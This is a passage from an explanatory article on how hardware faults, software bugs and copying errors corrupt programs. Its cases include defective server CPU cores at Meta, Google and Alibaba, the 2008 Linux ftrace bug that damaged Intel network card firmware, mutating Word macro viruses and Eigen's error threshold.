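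Computers that run identical software can fail together. On Ariane 5 flight 501, the backup guidance computer ran the same program as the main one, so the out-of-range data shut down both within a tenth of a second of each other. Airliner designers often reduce this risk by using computers from different manufacturers, with different hardware and software. The A320 has three spoiler elevator computers besides its two ELACs, and according to Astronomy, they check one another's calculations.

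However, both ELACs on an affected aircraft ran L104, and Airbus's instructions required mechanics to change both. A particle hits only one computer at a time, so the strike meets the condition of independence, but a flaw in how the software handles the resulting error doesn't, because both computers have it.

A faulty voter can cancel the benefit. If the voter fails with probability 0.001 and its failure always produces a wrong output, the whole system fails with a probability of about 0.001003, slightly worse than one computer. Engineers can use three voters as well, or keep the voter so simple that it seldom fails. Keeping it simple is harder when the inputs are sensor readings that differ slightly even when all the sensors work, because the software then needs a rule for how large a difference counts as a fault.

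An error of this kind may have injured people on Qantas flight 72 in 2008. One of the aircraft's three air data units, which supply measurements to the flight control computers, sent false readings of the angle between the wings and the oncoming air. The software that should have rejected them let some through, and the aircraft pitched violently downwards. Investigators thought radiation might have flipped a bit in the unit but could not establish the cause. According to Astronomy magazine, it was the only such incident in more than 28 million flight hours with that software.

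## Processors that compute wrongly: Meta, Google and Alibaba

A particle strike usually corrupts one bit without damaging the chip, but a manufacturing defect is permanent and can make intact code repeatedly give wrong results. A server processor contains dozens of cores, which are units that carry out instructions independently (the term is unrelated to "core code"). Often only one core is defective, so the same program can give the right answer on one core and a wrong answer on another.

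When a core multiplies two numbers, electrical signals must get through long chains of transistors before the next tick of the processor's clock. If a flawed transistor slows a signal, the core may record a 0 where a 1 should be. Only some numbers send a signal along that path, and heat can make the delay worse, so the core may compute correctly almost all the time. Error-correcting codes protect a server's memory and parts of its processor, but not every circuit that does arithmetic, so the core reports no error.

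### Facebook's missing files

Dixit, Pendharkar and colleagues (2021), in *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale*, traced one such defect at Facebook (now Meta). Facebook stores many files in compressed form and decompresses them on request. Before decompressing a file, the software calculates its size and skips the file if the size is zero. On one machine, this calculation sometimes returned zero for files that had contents. The software therefore never wrote those files to the output database, and the application that needed them failed.

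The files vanished only occasionally, because the system spread the work over many machines and only one was faulty. Engineers found it by making every machine log every step, though its own system logs showed nothing wrong. When they ran the job on that machine alone, it still failed at random, because it used several threads that could run on different cores. When they restricted it to a single thread, the failures became regular, occurring on core 59 and only for certain numbers.

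One of the failing calculations was 1.1 to the power of 53, rounded down to a whole number. The correct answer is 156, but core 59 returned 0 every time. It calculated 1.1 to the power of 52 correctly.

| Power of 1.1, fraction dropped | Result on the defective processor | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 52 | 142 | 142 |
| 53 | 0 | 156 |
| 68 | 0 | 652 |
| 78 | 1,692 | 1,692 |
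| 107 | 32,809 | 26,854 |

The paper lists the correct answers for −3, 3 and 107, and those for 53 and 68 come from ordinary arithmetic. The error in the last row would be the hardest to notice because 32,809 is a plausible file size. A file assigned a wrong but plausible size could be cut short instead of going missing.

The engineers still had to find the instruction responsible. The program was written in Scala, and a just-in-time compiler translated it as it ran, so there was no file of machine instructions to inspect. A tool that prints the translated code produced 430,000 lines, which the engineers reduced to 60 that reproduced the fault. They then used the short version to find other machines with the same problem. According to Facebook's summary of the work, *Mitigating the effects of silent data corruption at scale* (2021), such errors can take months to debug. By 2021 the company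 had tested hundreds of thousands of machines and found hundreds of defective processors.

### Google's "mercurial" cores

At Google, a large data analysis system began giving wrong answers after a change to a low-level software library. The change was correct, but it made servers use certain rarely used instructions more often, and a few servers executed them incorrectly. An investigator could easily have blamed the library, because undoing the change would probably have made the errors disappear.

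Hochschild, Turner and colleagues (2021), in *Cores that don't count*, call such cores "mercurial". They reported a few per several thousand machines but withheld the exact rate for business reasons. They also said that some cores begin to fail long after installation. The blog post *Unreliability At Scale* (2021) reproduces their list of consequences. One storage system lost live data because a core made errors while deleting data that was no longer needed. A corrupted database index gave wrong answers to some queries, depending on which copy of the database handled them. Other cores corrupted the kernel's working data, which crashed programs or the whole machine.

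One core made an error in AES, a standard encryption method. It could decrypt its own output, but any other core that tried got gibberish. A simpler cipher shows how an error can cancel itself. Suppose the rule is to move each letter three places along the alphabet, but a faulty core moves it four. It encrypts CAT as GEX, where a healthy core would produce FDW. To decrypt GEX, the faulty core moves each letter back four places and recovers CAT, while a healthy core moves each back three and gets DBU. Encrypting and decrypting a message on the faulty core therefore wouldn't reveal the error.

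### One million processors at Alibaba

Alibaba has published the exact figures that Facebook and Google withheld. *Understanding Silent Data Corruptions in a Large Production CPU Population* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2023) describes 32 months of tests on more than one million processors in 28 data centres. The chips' manufacturer supplied 633 test programs that imitate typical cloud work and compare the results with known answers. Alibaba ran them when a processor arrived from the factory, when it reached the data centre, and after its system software was installed. Once a machine was in use, Alibaba retested it about every three months.

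The tests identified 3.61 faulty processors in every 10,000, or about one in 2,800, and the manufacturer confirmed each fault. The rate ranged from 0.08 to 9.29 per 10,000 across nine processor designs, and newer designs were no better. The true rate is probably higher, because the researchers also found faulty processors that the test programs could not detect.

About 90% of the faulty processors failed before they entered service. This figure leaves out any processor that no test caught, so early testing may be less effective than it suggests. *Silent Data Corruption by 10x Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a few days of testing before deployment found only 12% of the defective machines. Later tests found another 29%, and the remaining 59% came to light in some other way.

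Wang and colleagues examined 27 of the faulty processors closely. In about half, only one core was defective, and in the rest all of them were. The errors affected five features:

- basic arithmetic and logic;
- vector operations, in which one instruction processes several numbers at once;
- floating-point calculation, which handles numbers with fractions;
- cache coherency, which keeps the copies of data held by different cores in agreement;
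- transactional memory, which makes a group of changes to shared memory take effect together or not at all.

These may not be the most fragile parts of a processor. Operating systems and applications use some other features so heavily that a fault there would cause a crash rather than a silent error.

The size of an error depended on the kind of data. Nearly all errors in 64-bit floating-point numbers changed the value by less than 0.02%, because they fell in the digits after the leading one. In 32-bit integers, 40% of the errors were larger than the correct value. In data that does not represent numbers, flipped bits were spread about evenly over all positions. This includes program files, where one wrong bit can change what an instruction does.

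Temperature also affected whether errors appeared. One processor failed a certain test only above 59°C, well within its normal range, and days of testing at lower temperatures found no errors. On another, one core produced errors only when the other cores were busy, because they shared its cooling and warmed it up. A more efficient version of the testing software found fewer errors on one faulty processor because running it generated less heat.

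### ITHICA and the disputed conclusions

Most tests compare a program's final result with a known answer or with the result from another core. *ITHICA* (Vavelidou, Fuller and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that places checks inside the program instead. As a compiler translates the program, the tool adds a second copy of each instruction it can safely repeat, and the program compares the two results as it runs. Both copies run on the same core, but they can still disagree because the result from a defective core often depends on what else the core has just done and on its electrical state. In 24% of the detections on one group of servers, both results were wrong but different.

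The researchers ran the tool on more than 3,000 servers that Google had taken out of service for suspicious behaviour. They applied it mainly to cpu-check, Google's published set of test programs, which already compares its own final results. Those original checks found 64 defective servers. The inserted checks found 89, or 39% more, but missed six that the original checks caught. When the researchers added the same checks to ordinary data-centre programs, they found another 11, bringing the total for the inserted checks to 100.

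The 39% figure comes from servers already under suspicion and one set of test programs, so it doesn't measure the share of faulty machines that companies overlook across their fleets. The researchers intensively tested 20 servers with confirmed defects, and on six of them neither the original checks nor the newly inserted ones found an error. Repeating an instruction also fails to expose a core that always makes the same mistake, as Google's AES core did.

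Vavelidou and colleagues dispute three earlier conclusions. One is Alibaba's finding that programs which triggered an error used the defective instruction far more often than programs which didn't. In the new study, 22 servers failed under only one program, although other programs used the same faulty instruction. On 13 of those servers, another program used it more often and still ran without a detected error. The instructions that ran just before the faulty one appeared to matter more than how often it was used.

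Researchers also disagree about whether the right instruction and the right input are enough to reproduce a fault. Mei and colleagues relied on short tests in a study of vector instructions. Vavelidou and colleagues could examine 14 servers in this way, and only one failed when it ran the suspect instruction by itself, even with inputs that had triggered the fault before. One more failed with a short block of code. The fault in Facebook's core 59, which gave the same wrong answer every time, may therefore have been unusually easy to reproduce.

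The third dispute is about which part of the processor is defective. Among 93 servers, 44% made errors in more than one type of instruction. Vector instructions failed on 46 servers, but 31 of those servers also made errors in other instructions, so the vector circuits may not have been to blame. Alibaba's five features describe the work that went wrong fairly well, but they don't reliably identify the defective circuit. Wang and colleagues had suggested that developers could focus on this limited set of features, which now looks risky. The failure rate of 3.61 per 10,000 does not depend on any of these points.

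### How a wrong program gets a valid checksum

In the cases so far, the program was intact and only its results were wrong. But a defective core could also corrupt a program when a compiler produces it. Compilers often work out fixed calculations in advance and store the answers in the finished program. Suppose a programmer sets a limit of 1.1 to the power of 53, rounded down, and the compiler runs on a core with the same defect as core 59. It could write 0 into the program instead of 156. If the company then computed a checksum from the finished file, signed the file and sent it to customers, every copy would pass its checks and use the wrong limit, even on machines without the defect.

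Whether a checksum can help depends on the order of events. In the table below, the checksum is the sum of three stored numbers, whose correct values are 156, 20 and 7.

| What goes wrong | Numbers stored | Checksum stored | Checksum recomputed later | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 156, 20, 7 | 183 | 183 | passes |
| A number changes after the checksum is made | 0, 20, 7 | 183 | 27 | fails, and reveals the damage |
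| The core gets a number wrong before the checksum is made | 0, 20, 7 | 27 | 27 | passes, although the data is wrong |
| The core gets the checksum wrong | 156, 20, 7 | 191 | 183 | fails, although the data is right |

Wang and colleagues warn of the error in the third row and encountered the one in the fourth row at Alibaba, where a storage application kept reporting damaged user data. After weeks of debugging, engineers found that one processor sometimes gave a wrong result for the instruction used to calculate checksums. Some common checksum methods rely heavily on vector operations, so the check can be more vulnerable to such faults than the computation it protects.

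Compression carries the same risk as compiling, because every computer that unpacks a faulty archive gets the same damaged program. Copying is safer if the original checksum is sent with the file and another machine checks the copy against it. If the copying machine calculates a new checksum from its own copy, a damaged copy will pass later checks as the correct version. An encryption error like the one at Google would probably be noticed quickly, because no other machine could read the file.

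Facebook, Google and Alibaba describe no case in which a faulty core compiled, compressed or copied a program wrongly and the damaged program was then stored. The danger to core code is therefore an inference, but a small one, because faulty cores have corrupted stored data, database indexes and the kernel's working memory, and a program file is also stored data. The same reasoning applies to the weights of an AI model.

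### What testing and duplicate computation cost

Dixit and colleagues distinguish tests that take a machine out of service from small tests that run alongside its normal work. The alternative to testing is to do the real work twice and compare the results.

| Method | What it catches | What it misses | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Periodic testing out of service | defects that the test programs can trigger | errors between tests, and faults that need unusual heat or a rare sequence of instructions | about 10.5 hours per processor every three months at Alibaba |
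| Small tests during production | some defects that appear between the longer tests | faults that need long or demanding tests | little downtime, but some processor time |
| Repeating instructions on one core | errors that differ between the two attempts | errors that are the same both times | about 2.2 times the running time for arithmetic |
| Repeating the work on another machine | almost any wrong result | errors that both machines make | at least twice the computing |

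The 10.5 hours are about 0.5% of a processor's time. Wang and colleagues cut the testing to about one hour by spending most of it on tests that had found faults before. In one part of Alibaba's fleet, 560 of the 633 test programs had never found any. The shorter version also caught more of the known errors, but the researchers evaluated it on processors whose faults they had already studied, so the result is probably too favorable. To prevent faults that appear only in a hot processor, they briefly slowed its work whenever it became too warm. In a simulation, these slowdowns took less than a second per hour.

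Testing identifies a bad machine but doesn't repair the data it has already corrupted. With three months between tests, a core that starts making errors soon after passing one could corrupt files for most of that time.

Small tests during production shorten this gap. According to Mitra and colleagues, these tests can run in idle processor time, so users notice no interruption. Vavelidou and colleagues hope to adapt their own method for this purpose. One error is enough to show that a server is defective, so the program can compare results less often. Comparing after every eighth instruction cut the running time for arithmetic from 2.2 to about 1.6 times normal, and the checks still found every server that had failed more than once. But a thorough check of memory operations made the program run about 42 times as long, which is practical only on a machine that is out of service.

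Duplicate computation is the only one of these methods that can stop a wrong result before anyone uses it. Wang and colleagues consider it too expensive to use for every application but suitable for a few critical ones. Compiling core code is a good candidate, because a company compiles a release once and may run it on millions of machines. It can build the program on two machines and compare the files, if the same source code always produces the same file. The second build should use a different processor, not just another core, because every core was defective in about half of Alibaba's faulty processors.

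## The Linux tracing tool that overwrote network card firmware

In the summer of 2008, test versions of the Linux kernel began to disable Intel network cards. The kernel's tracing tool, which was designed to rewrite the kernel's own instructions, tried to patch code that was no longer there. The write reached the network card instead and damaged the firmware and settings in the card's permanent memory. Of the documented cases, this is the most literal example of self-modifying software changing core code by accident.

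### Why the tracer rewrote the kernel

Ftrace, the tool responsible, can list every function the kernel runs and which function called it. Developers use these lists to find faults and delays. To make the lists possible, the compiler inserts a call to a small routine named mcount at the start of almost every function.

Hardly anyone is tracing at a given moment, but the calls slow the kernel down all the time. Even if the routine they call does nothing but return, they add 13% to the running time, according to *ftrace* (Rostedt, 2019), a talk by the tool's main developer. Ftrace therefore used the same method as static keys. It overwrote the calls with no-ops and restored them when someone turned tracing on (Corbet, *Kernel development*, 2008).

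Changing code in this way is risky on a machine with several processors, because one may run an instruction while another is halfway through changing it. In Rostedt's example, one such call is E8 1B D0 1E 00, and the no-op that replaces it is 0F 1F 44 00 00. If a second processor reads the code when only the first two bytes have changed, it gets 0F 1F D0 1E 00. It treats the first three bytes as a no-op and then reaches 1E, which is not a valid instruction on a 64-bit x86 processor.

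To prevent this, ftrace stopped all the other processors while it patched. Stopping them for every call would have taken too long, so it patched the calls in batches. When a function ran for the first time, its mcount call added the call's address to a list. A background task later stopped the other processors and replaced all the listed calls. In the meantime, the code at a listed address could disappear.

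### How the write reached the card

Much of the Linux kernel, including most device drivers, comes in modules, which the kernel loads when it needs them. A module's start-up code runs only once, so the kernel then discards it and reuses the space. However, ftrace kept the discarded code's addresses in its list.

A driver controls a device through registers, which the kernel reaches through addresses as if they were memory. On 32-bit systems, the kernel took the addresses for modules and for device registers from the same range. Jesse Brandeburg, an Intel engineer who worked on the e1000e driver for these cards, set out the resulting sequence on Ubuntu's bug tracker, Launchpad:

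1. A module loads and runs its start-up code. A call in that code adds its address, for example F8A01003, to ftrace's list.
2. The start-up code finishes, and the kernel discards it.
3. The e1000e driver loads and asks the kernel for a block of addresses. It receives one that includes F8A01003, which now leads to the registers that control writing and erasing of the card's permanent memory.
4. The background task reaches F8A01003 on its list and tries to replace the old call with a no-op.
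5. A meaningless value reaches the registers. Depending on that value, the card changes a byte of its permanent memory or erases a whole block.
6. The driver detects the damage the next time it loads.

Rostedt's first diagnosis, *disable CONFIG_DYNAMIC_FTRACE due to possible memory corruption on module unload* (2008), described the same error with modules that the kernel had unloaded completely. Discarding start-up code creates more opportunities for this error because it leaves old addresses behind even when the module stays loaded.

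The kernel kept running after the bad write. Users learned of the damage only later, when the driver reported that the card's contents did not match their checksum. Some could read only the value FF from the card, which is what erased flash memory usually contains.

### Why the safeguard failed

The ftrace developers had foreseen that an address might no longer hold the expected call, so the tool patched code with the compare-and-exchange instruction, cmpxchg. This instruction stores a new value at an address only if the address holds the value the program expects. If another module or ordinary data had taken over the address, the comparison would almost always have failed and the contents would have stayed the same.

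On x86 processors, the cmpxchg instruction writes to its target even when the comparison fails, because the processor writes back the value it has just read. This leaves ordinary memory unchanged, but it can affect a device register, which may report the device's status when read and start an operation when written to. Rostedt said only that the result of using cmpxchg on device memory is undefined and probably includes a write. Brandeburg called the value written "random junk", and neither of them identified it.

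The cmpxchg instruction was left over from an earlier design, in which ftrace patched each call immediately without stopping the other processors. It was useful there because no other processor could change the value between the comparison and the write. After other developers warned Rostedt that this design was dangerous, he made ftrace stop the other processors but kept cmpxchg as a last check. By then, an ordinary read and comparison would have been enough. Ftrace could have skipped the write whenever the contents didn't match, and the card would probably have survived.

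### The search for the cause

David Vrabel reported the first damaged card on 8 August 2008, according to the kernel bug tracker entry *e1000e* (2008). Linux distributors took more than a month to respond (Corbet, 2008, *e1000e and the joy of development kernels*).

The network driver seemed the likely cause because it normally wrote to the card. An older Intel driver, e1000, had recently had a similar problem, which developers fixed by preventing two tasks from using the card's memory at once. The maintainer of the bug list closed the e1000e report because of that fix, then reopened it when a user pointed out that the fix was for a different driver.

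Suspicion also fell on graphics software, because many of the damaged machines had Intel graphics and some had suffered a graphics crash just before the network card failed. A report of the problem on a machine with NVIDIA graphics weakened that theory, according to Corbet's *Kernel development* of 1 October.

Few people could risk testing any of these ideas. Many of the network cards were chips built into laptops, so reproducing the fault could mean returning the whole computer to its maker. One developer said he would leave the work to Intel because HP would not be pleased if he kept sending his laptop back. Some users tried to repair the damage with an Intel utility, but on several machines it left the computer unable to detect the card.

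Most distributors withdrew the affected kernels or disabled the driver. Ubuntu disabled it, and Zimmerman (2008), in *2.6.27 e1000e driver places Intel ICH8 and ICH9 gigE chipsets at risk*, said the problem had affected only an early test version. These measures protected users but also meant fewer people might come across a clue.

In early October, the driver still seemed to be at fault. Gleixner (2008) confirmed that two tasks could use the card's control registers at the same time, so data meant for one command might end up in another. A warning he used to detect this overlap appeared about once in 50 starts on a test version of Fedora. He thought the flaw could corrupt the card, but could only guess why a long-standing bug had suddenly begun to do damage.

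The first tests of a fix gave conflicting results. Jiri Kosina, a developer at the distributor SUSE, reported that a colleague had installed patches for the flaw on a machine that used to fail within a few attempts, and that it had now survived several tens of attempts (quoted in Brandeburg, 2008). Brandeburg replied that at Intel the damage stopped only when the driver made its addresses for the card read-only, and returned when he removed that protection. This suggested that something else was writing to the card. Kosina objected that a blocked write should have left an error in the kernel's log, and Gleixner had not seen one.

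SUSE's result was misleading, possibly because the test used a kernel in which the real cause, ftrace's code patching, was already turned off. Jaeger (2008) writes in *Intel e1000e Corruption Fixed* that openSUSE had turned it off in most of its kernels on 24 September, "by pure luck". Kosina did not say which kernel the SUSE test used.

Intel's engineers found the cause by bisection. They tested a kernel version halfway between a good one and a bad one, then repeated this with whichever half contained the change that caused the fault. Searching 8,000 changes this way takes about 13 rounds if every test result is reliable. But when a fault is intermittent, a bad kernel can pass the test. If the fault strikes in one start out of five, a bad kernel will get through ten starts in a row about 11% of the time. According to Corbet, the engineers worked through a box of network adapters and ruined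 many of them before they identified ftrace as the cause. Rostedt announced the finding on 15 October, nearly ten weeks after the first report.

### The dispute over blame

Brandeburg wrote that the driver had never been at fault. In a reply on Launchpad, Rostedt accepted that ftrace had a bug but insisted that the driver had one too, because it left the card in a state where one random write could disable it. He was glad that ftrace had caused the damage, because it did so consistently enough for engineers to find the bug. A rarer stray write from elsewhere in the kernel could have destroyed cards without anyone discovering why.

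Linus Torvalds, who leads Linux development, blamed the hardware before anyone knew the cause. He thought the real bug was a design that let software disable the card and apparently lacked even a lock. The hardware did have a lock, which Intel's patch, quoted by Kosina (2008) in *e1000e*, turned on. The lock made the hardware ignore all commands to write or erase the card's part of the permanent memory until someone switched the machine off and on again. A patch in the bug tracker also locked the registers that control this lock, since a stray write might otherwise have released it.

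The driver could have used the lock from the start, which supports Rostedt's view. A user had suggested something similar in the bug tracker while the cause was still unknown, asking whether a network driver needed to be able to rewrite its own firmware. But locking the card fixed only half the problem, because other drivers took addresses from the same range and ftrace could have written to their devices too.

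Most of the damage was probably reversible. Karsten Keil at SUSE developed a repair method, and one user reported that he had fully restored a card using a copy of the contents from an identical machine. Before the repair, his card still responded, but with the wrong identification numbers, so both Linux and Windows ignored it. Seifried (2009), in *Security Lessons*, writes that the problem was largely confined to a few kernel versions.

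### Old addresses and new contents

Ftrace's list of addresses was correct when it was made, but it became wrong when the kernel gave the same addresses to the card, because an address only identifies a location, whatever is stored there. The same thing can happen without any hardware. Suppose an installer records that a setting is on line 40 of a file, and another program then adds a line at the top. If the installer then replaces line 40, it destroys a different setting and leaves the old one in place.

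A program that edits itself can avoid this by deleting an entry from its records as soon as the code it refers to moves or disappears. It can also check what is at an address just before writing there. Ftrace only did the check, and the check itself could cause damage.

Linux 2.6.27 already locked the cards, and 2.6.27.1 disabled ftrace's code patching by marking the feature as broken. Version 2.6.28 changed the design so that the places to patch are listed when developers build the kernel or a module, rather than collected while the kernel runs. The kernel now replaces the calls at start-up, or as it loads each module, so old addresses no longer wait in a queue. One kernel that Rostedt examined in 2019 had 39,317 of these places and kept a record for each, with a marker to prevent changes to a module's functions until they were ready.

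The new version also stopped using cmpxchg. According to a comment in a kernel change by Ingo Molnar, the patching code must read the location, compare its contents with what should be there, and write only if they match. If any of these steps fails, the code must report which one. After any mismatch, ftrace issues a warning and turns itself off.

Current kernels also use the memory permissions described earlier, which keep code read-only except during an approved patch. This rule covers modules as well as the main kernel, according to the Linux kernel documentation, and on most types of processor the person building the kernel cannot turn it off. On x86 processors, ftrace also holds a lock while it patches, so that module loading and live patching can't change the permissions halfway through.

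These permissions alone would not have protected the network cards, because ftrace wrote to a device whose registers must stay writable for the driver to use them.

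## Word macro viruses that changed as they copied themselves

Ftrace damaged each network card separately, and no card passed the damage on. But when a program copies itself, an accidental change can spread, because every copy of the altered version contains it. This happened repeatedly in the 1990s to viruses that infected Microsoft Word documents. They amount to a natural experiment, because only the altered copies that still worked kept spreading until researchers collected them.

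A macro is a small program inside a document or template that Word can run when the user opens or saves a file, for example. A typical macro virus had a macro named AutoOpen, which ran as soon as someone opened an infected document. The macro copied the virus into the global template, which Word loads every time it starts, and from there into other documents. The first macro viruses for Word appeared in 1995. According to *big macro attack*, macro viruses accounted for 80% of virus attacks on companies in a 1997 survey. *Throwback Thursday* (Muttik, 1999) put the number of known macro viruses at about 5,000.

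### NPAD, Rapi and Dzt

NPAD was one of the most common Word macro viruses. According to the security company F-Secure, it apparently came from Indonesia and consisted of a single AutoOpen macro, which counted its own replications and displayed a line of text after the 23rd. In *Mushy Mutating Macros*, the anti-virus researcher Dave Chess reports more than 70 variants of NPAD and attributes nearly all of them to simple corruption, in which random garbage overwrites part of a macro. He suspects that a bug in Word or a similar program caused the corruption, but he does not identify the bug.

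About half of NPAD's 100 lines belonged to its payload, the part of a virus that does something other than spread. The payload rarely ran, so damage there left the copying intact. We can't tell from the 70 variants how often corruption was harmless, because copies that could no longer spread were unlikely to reach a researcher. Chess says that corruption generally destroyed viruses made of one small macro.

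The Rapi virus changed because of a bug in its own copying routine, as the anti-virus researcher Vesselin Bontchev describes in *Macro Virus Identification Problems*. An infected document originally held seven macros. When the virus spread through Word's Save command instead of Save As, it failed to copy some of them. The smaller set could still spread, but it soon lost more macros, leaving only three in each document. Those three copied themselves without further losses.

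Muttik gives a simpler example of the same process. Suppose a virus consists of the macros AutoOpen, FileSave and FileSaveAs, and FileSaveAs has no instruction to copy FileSave. The virus copies itself completely when it spreads through someone opening a document, but a copy made through Save As lacks FileSave, and so do all its descendants. Some macro sets shortened this way can no longer spread.

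Rapi's payload was in a large macro that played no part in copying and survived both losses. If corruption changed that macro in the full version, three new variants could follow, one for each stage. Damage to other macros sometimes disappeared when the virus lost the damaged parts. The variant Rapi.C, for example, differed from the original Rapi only in parts that the virus later lost, so both had the same final form.

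Dzt had two macros, and Chess says that either could spread without the other. A variant called Dzt.B contained only one of them. Bontchev found that many disinfection tools could create it by accident on a computer that already had another virus, Concept:

1. Concept infects the global template. One of its macros is called FileSaveAs.
2. Dzt infects the same template. It adds a macro called FileSave and replaces Concept's FileSaveAs with its own macro of the same name.
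3. A tool that knows Concept but not Dzt finds traces of Concept and deletes all the macros with Concept's names, including FileSaveAs.
4. Dzt's FileSave macro remains and continues to spread alone.

The tool had the same flaw as ftrace, which used an old address after the contents at that address had changed. Bontchev's remedy is to check the contents of every macro before deleting any.

Other viruses grew as they copied themselves. Cebu copied every macro it found, apparently because its author assumed that a document would contain only the virus's macros. As a result, it carried users' own macros into other documents. One of Bontchev's customers tried to remove Cebu with a Microsoft anti-virus tool, which was itself a set of Word macros, and then found the tool's macros in all his documents.

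Microsoft's software also altered macros. Word 97 could not run WordBasic, the macro language of earlier versions, so it translated old macros automatically when a user opened a document. Bontchev, in *The "Pros" and "Cons" of WordBasic Virus Upconversion*, found that this translation replaced tabs with spaces, and that the number of spaces depended on a setting many users didn't know existed. Two computers could therefore produce different programs from the same macro.

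The extra spaces were harmless, but Word also renamed some macros, which caused failures. The new language reserved certain words, including "Exit", so Word renamed a macro called Exit to "Exit_". It corrected ordinary calls to that macro but not the instructions that copied macros by name. Viruses therefore lost the renamed macro when they next spread, and legitimate macro packages often stopped working.

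### Why the altered code kept running

Much of the text in a macro virus was not needed for spreading. Besides payloads, macros contained comments, which the computer ignores. A virus called Johnny had one macro that contained only a comment from its author. If a suspicious user deleted that macro, the rest of the virus still worked and began to spread as a new variant.

The code that spread the virus needed only about one line for each macro it copied, so random damage was unlikely to hit it. There were also often several copies of this code. Virus writers who wanted their virus to spread at several points, such as when a document was opened or saved, usually pasted the same code into several macros. Bontchev attributes this to laziness, but it meant that the virus could lose one of those macros and still spread through the others.

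WordBasic also tolerated errors. It was an interpreted language, so Word detected a damaged line only when it tried to run that line. Many viruses contained the command "On Error Resume Next", which makes the interpreter skip a line that fails and continue with the next one it can run.

The same command can hide damage in a legitimate program. Suppose a macro calculates a customer's discount on one line and saves the invoice on the next. If the first line is damaged and the interpreter skips it, the macro saves an invoice for the full price and displays no error. The virus variants show only that damaged code could keep copying itself, since everything else they did could have stopped working.

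By contrast, Chess writes that accidental changes almost always stopped machine-code viruses from spreading, because these viruses were compact and nearly every byte was necessary. One exception was Frodo, which had a bug that sometimes corrupted a small part of its own code. The damage was in the payload, so Frodo kept spreading. When the payload ran, it froze the computer instead of overwriting part of the hard disk as its author had intended.

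Larger programs are less fragile than these viruses. *Software Mutational Robustness* (2012) describes random changes to 22 programs, 14 of them in practical use. More than 30% of the changes did not affect the programs' test results, whether the researchers altered the source code or the instructions produced from it. This figure was only weakly related to how thoroughly the tests covered the program. A program can still pass its tests with a fault in something they don't check. The researchers changed whole instructions, so the figure is not the proportion of single bit flips that are harmless.

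### How much copying error a program can survive

If copying is unreliable enough, a program will disappear even when it spreads faster than its damaged descendants. Manfred Eigen published a theory of this limit, now called the error threshold, in his 1971 work on the origin of life. *Rigorous mathematical analysis of the quasispecies model* (Bratus, Novozhilov and Semenov, 2017) reviews the mathematics.

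Suppose a program has *L* essential bits, and each is copied wrongly with probability *u*, independently of the others. A copy has no errors in those bits with probability (1 − *u*)^*L*. Suppose also that the original makes *s* copies in the time an altered version makes one. For every copy that an altered version makes, the original then makes *s*(1 − *u*)^*L* perfect copies of itself. If this number is below 1, the original becomes a smaller share of the population in every generation. It persists only if

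*s*(1 − *u*)^*L* > 1

Taking natural logarithms gives ln(*s*) + *L* ln(1 − *u*) > 0. When *u* is small, ln(1 − *u*) is very close to −*u*, so the condition becomes approximately

*L* < ln(*s*)/*u*

A program with 10,000 essential bits that spreads twice as fast as its altered copies can persist only if its error rate is below ln(2)/10,000, or about 0.00007, which is one wrong bit in roughly 14,000. Halving the number of essential bits to 5,000 doubles the limit to about 0.00014. An error rate of 0.0001 would therefore eliminate the longer program but not the shorter one.

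| Essential bits | Error rate per bit | Perfect copies | *s*(1 − *u*)^*L* with *s* = 2 | Original program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.00005 | 61% | 1.21 | persists |
| 10,000 | 0.0001 | 37% | 0.74 | disappears |
| 5,000 | 0.0001 | 61% | 1.21 | persists |
| 5,000 | 0.0002 | 37% | 0.74 | disappears |

Only essential bits count towards *L*, so unused passages helped NPAD. With half its code irrelevant to spreading, it could tolerate about twice the error rate of a virus of the same length that needed every line. The limit also depends on the logarithm of *s*, so a twentyfold advantage in spreading allows only about 4.3 times the error rate that a twofold advantage does.

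The formula assumes that every altered version is equally inferior and that no later error restores the original. Bratus and colleagues warn that it applies only to this case, and some patterns of advantage produce no sharp threshold. The formula also describes a very large population. In a small one, the original can die out by chance at any error rate. However, *Mutation-selection dynamics and error threshold in an evolutionary model for Turing Machines* (2011) explains that this takes, on average, several orders of magnitude longer when the error rate is below the threshold.

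Rapi did not meet the assumption about inferior copies. If its shortened versions spread as well as the original, *s* was 1, and the condition fails at any error rate above zero. Shortened versions would then gradually replace the complete one, even though the virus as a whole kept spreading.

Ordinary digital copying has an error rate far below the threshold of 0.00007. At the top of the range of memory error rates reported for Google's servers, described earlier, a bit that spends one second in memory during copying has a chance of about 2 in 100 trillion of changing. That is more than three billion times below the threshold, even without error correction. This rough estimate leaves out faults in disks, networks and processors, but if these made copying a thousand times less reliable, the error rate would still be millions of times below the threshold. At the threshold itself, every copy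 of a one-megabyte file would contain about 550 wrong bits, and few programs would still work after being installed.

Memory errors this rare are very unlikely to have corrupted so many macros, which supports Chess's suspicion that a software bug was responsible. The estimate covers only errors in copying existing bits, not faults that accumulate when an AI agent rewrites its own code.

### Programs designed to survive mutation

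Researchers have built simulated computers that deliberately introduce errors when programs copy themselves. *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (Ray, 1991) describes Tierra, one of the first. Ray started it with a single 80-instruction program that only copied itself. As programs multiplied, Tierra removed old ones to make room, and it tended to remove programs sooner if they caused many errors.

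Tierra flipped one bit for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied, so between 3% and 8% of the copies of the first program had a copying error. It also flipped a random bit in memory for every 10,000 instructions run, and occasionally made an instruction give a slightly wrong result. Each instruction had five bits, so the copying error rate was 0.00008 to 0.0002 per bit. This would be too high for the program of 10,000 essential bits in the example above, but Ray's program had only 400. With a twofold advantage, its threshold would be about 0.0017, at least eight times the actual rate, even if every bit was essential.

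A single flipped bit could produce a parasite in Tierra. Ray's program found its own parts by searching for short patterns of instructions, and one flip could change the pattern that marked the start of its copying routine into the one that marked the end of the program. The program then measured its length as 45 instructions instead of 80 and made a copy without the copying routine. The copy could not reproduce alone, but Tierra allowed programs to run each other's code, so it used the copying routine of a nearby complete program. Parasites typically appeared within the first few million instructions of a run.

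Ray doubted that programs in ordinary machine code could evolve, because almost any change would break them. He therefore designed a language for Tierra that tolerated change, as Ray (1995), in *The Genetic Language*, explains. It differed from ordinary machine code in several ways:

- All 32 possible patterns of five bits were valid instructions, so a flip always turned one valid instruction into another.
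- If an instruction could not do its work, the simulated processor skipped it and continued with the next one.
- Instructions contained no numbers. A program that needed a number had to build it in several steps. In ordinary machine code, numbers inside instructions create billions of possible bit patterns, and Ray suspected that this made the code more fragile.
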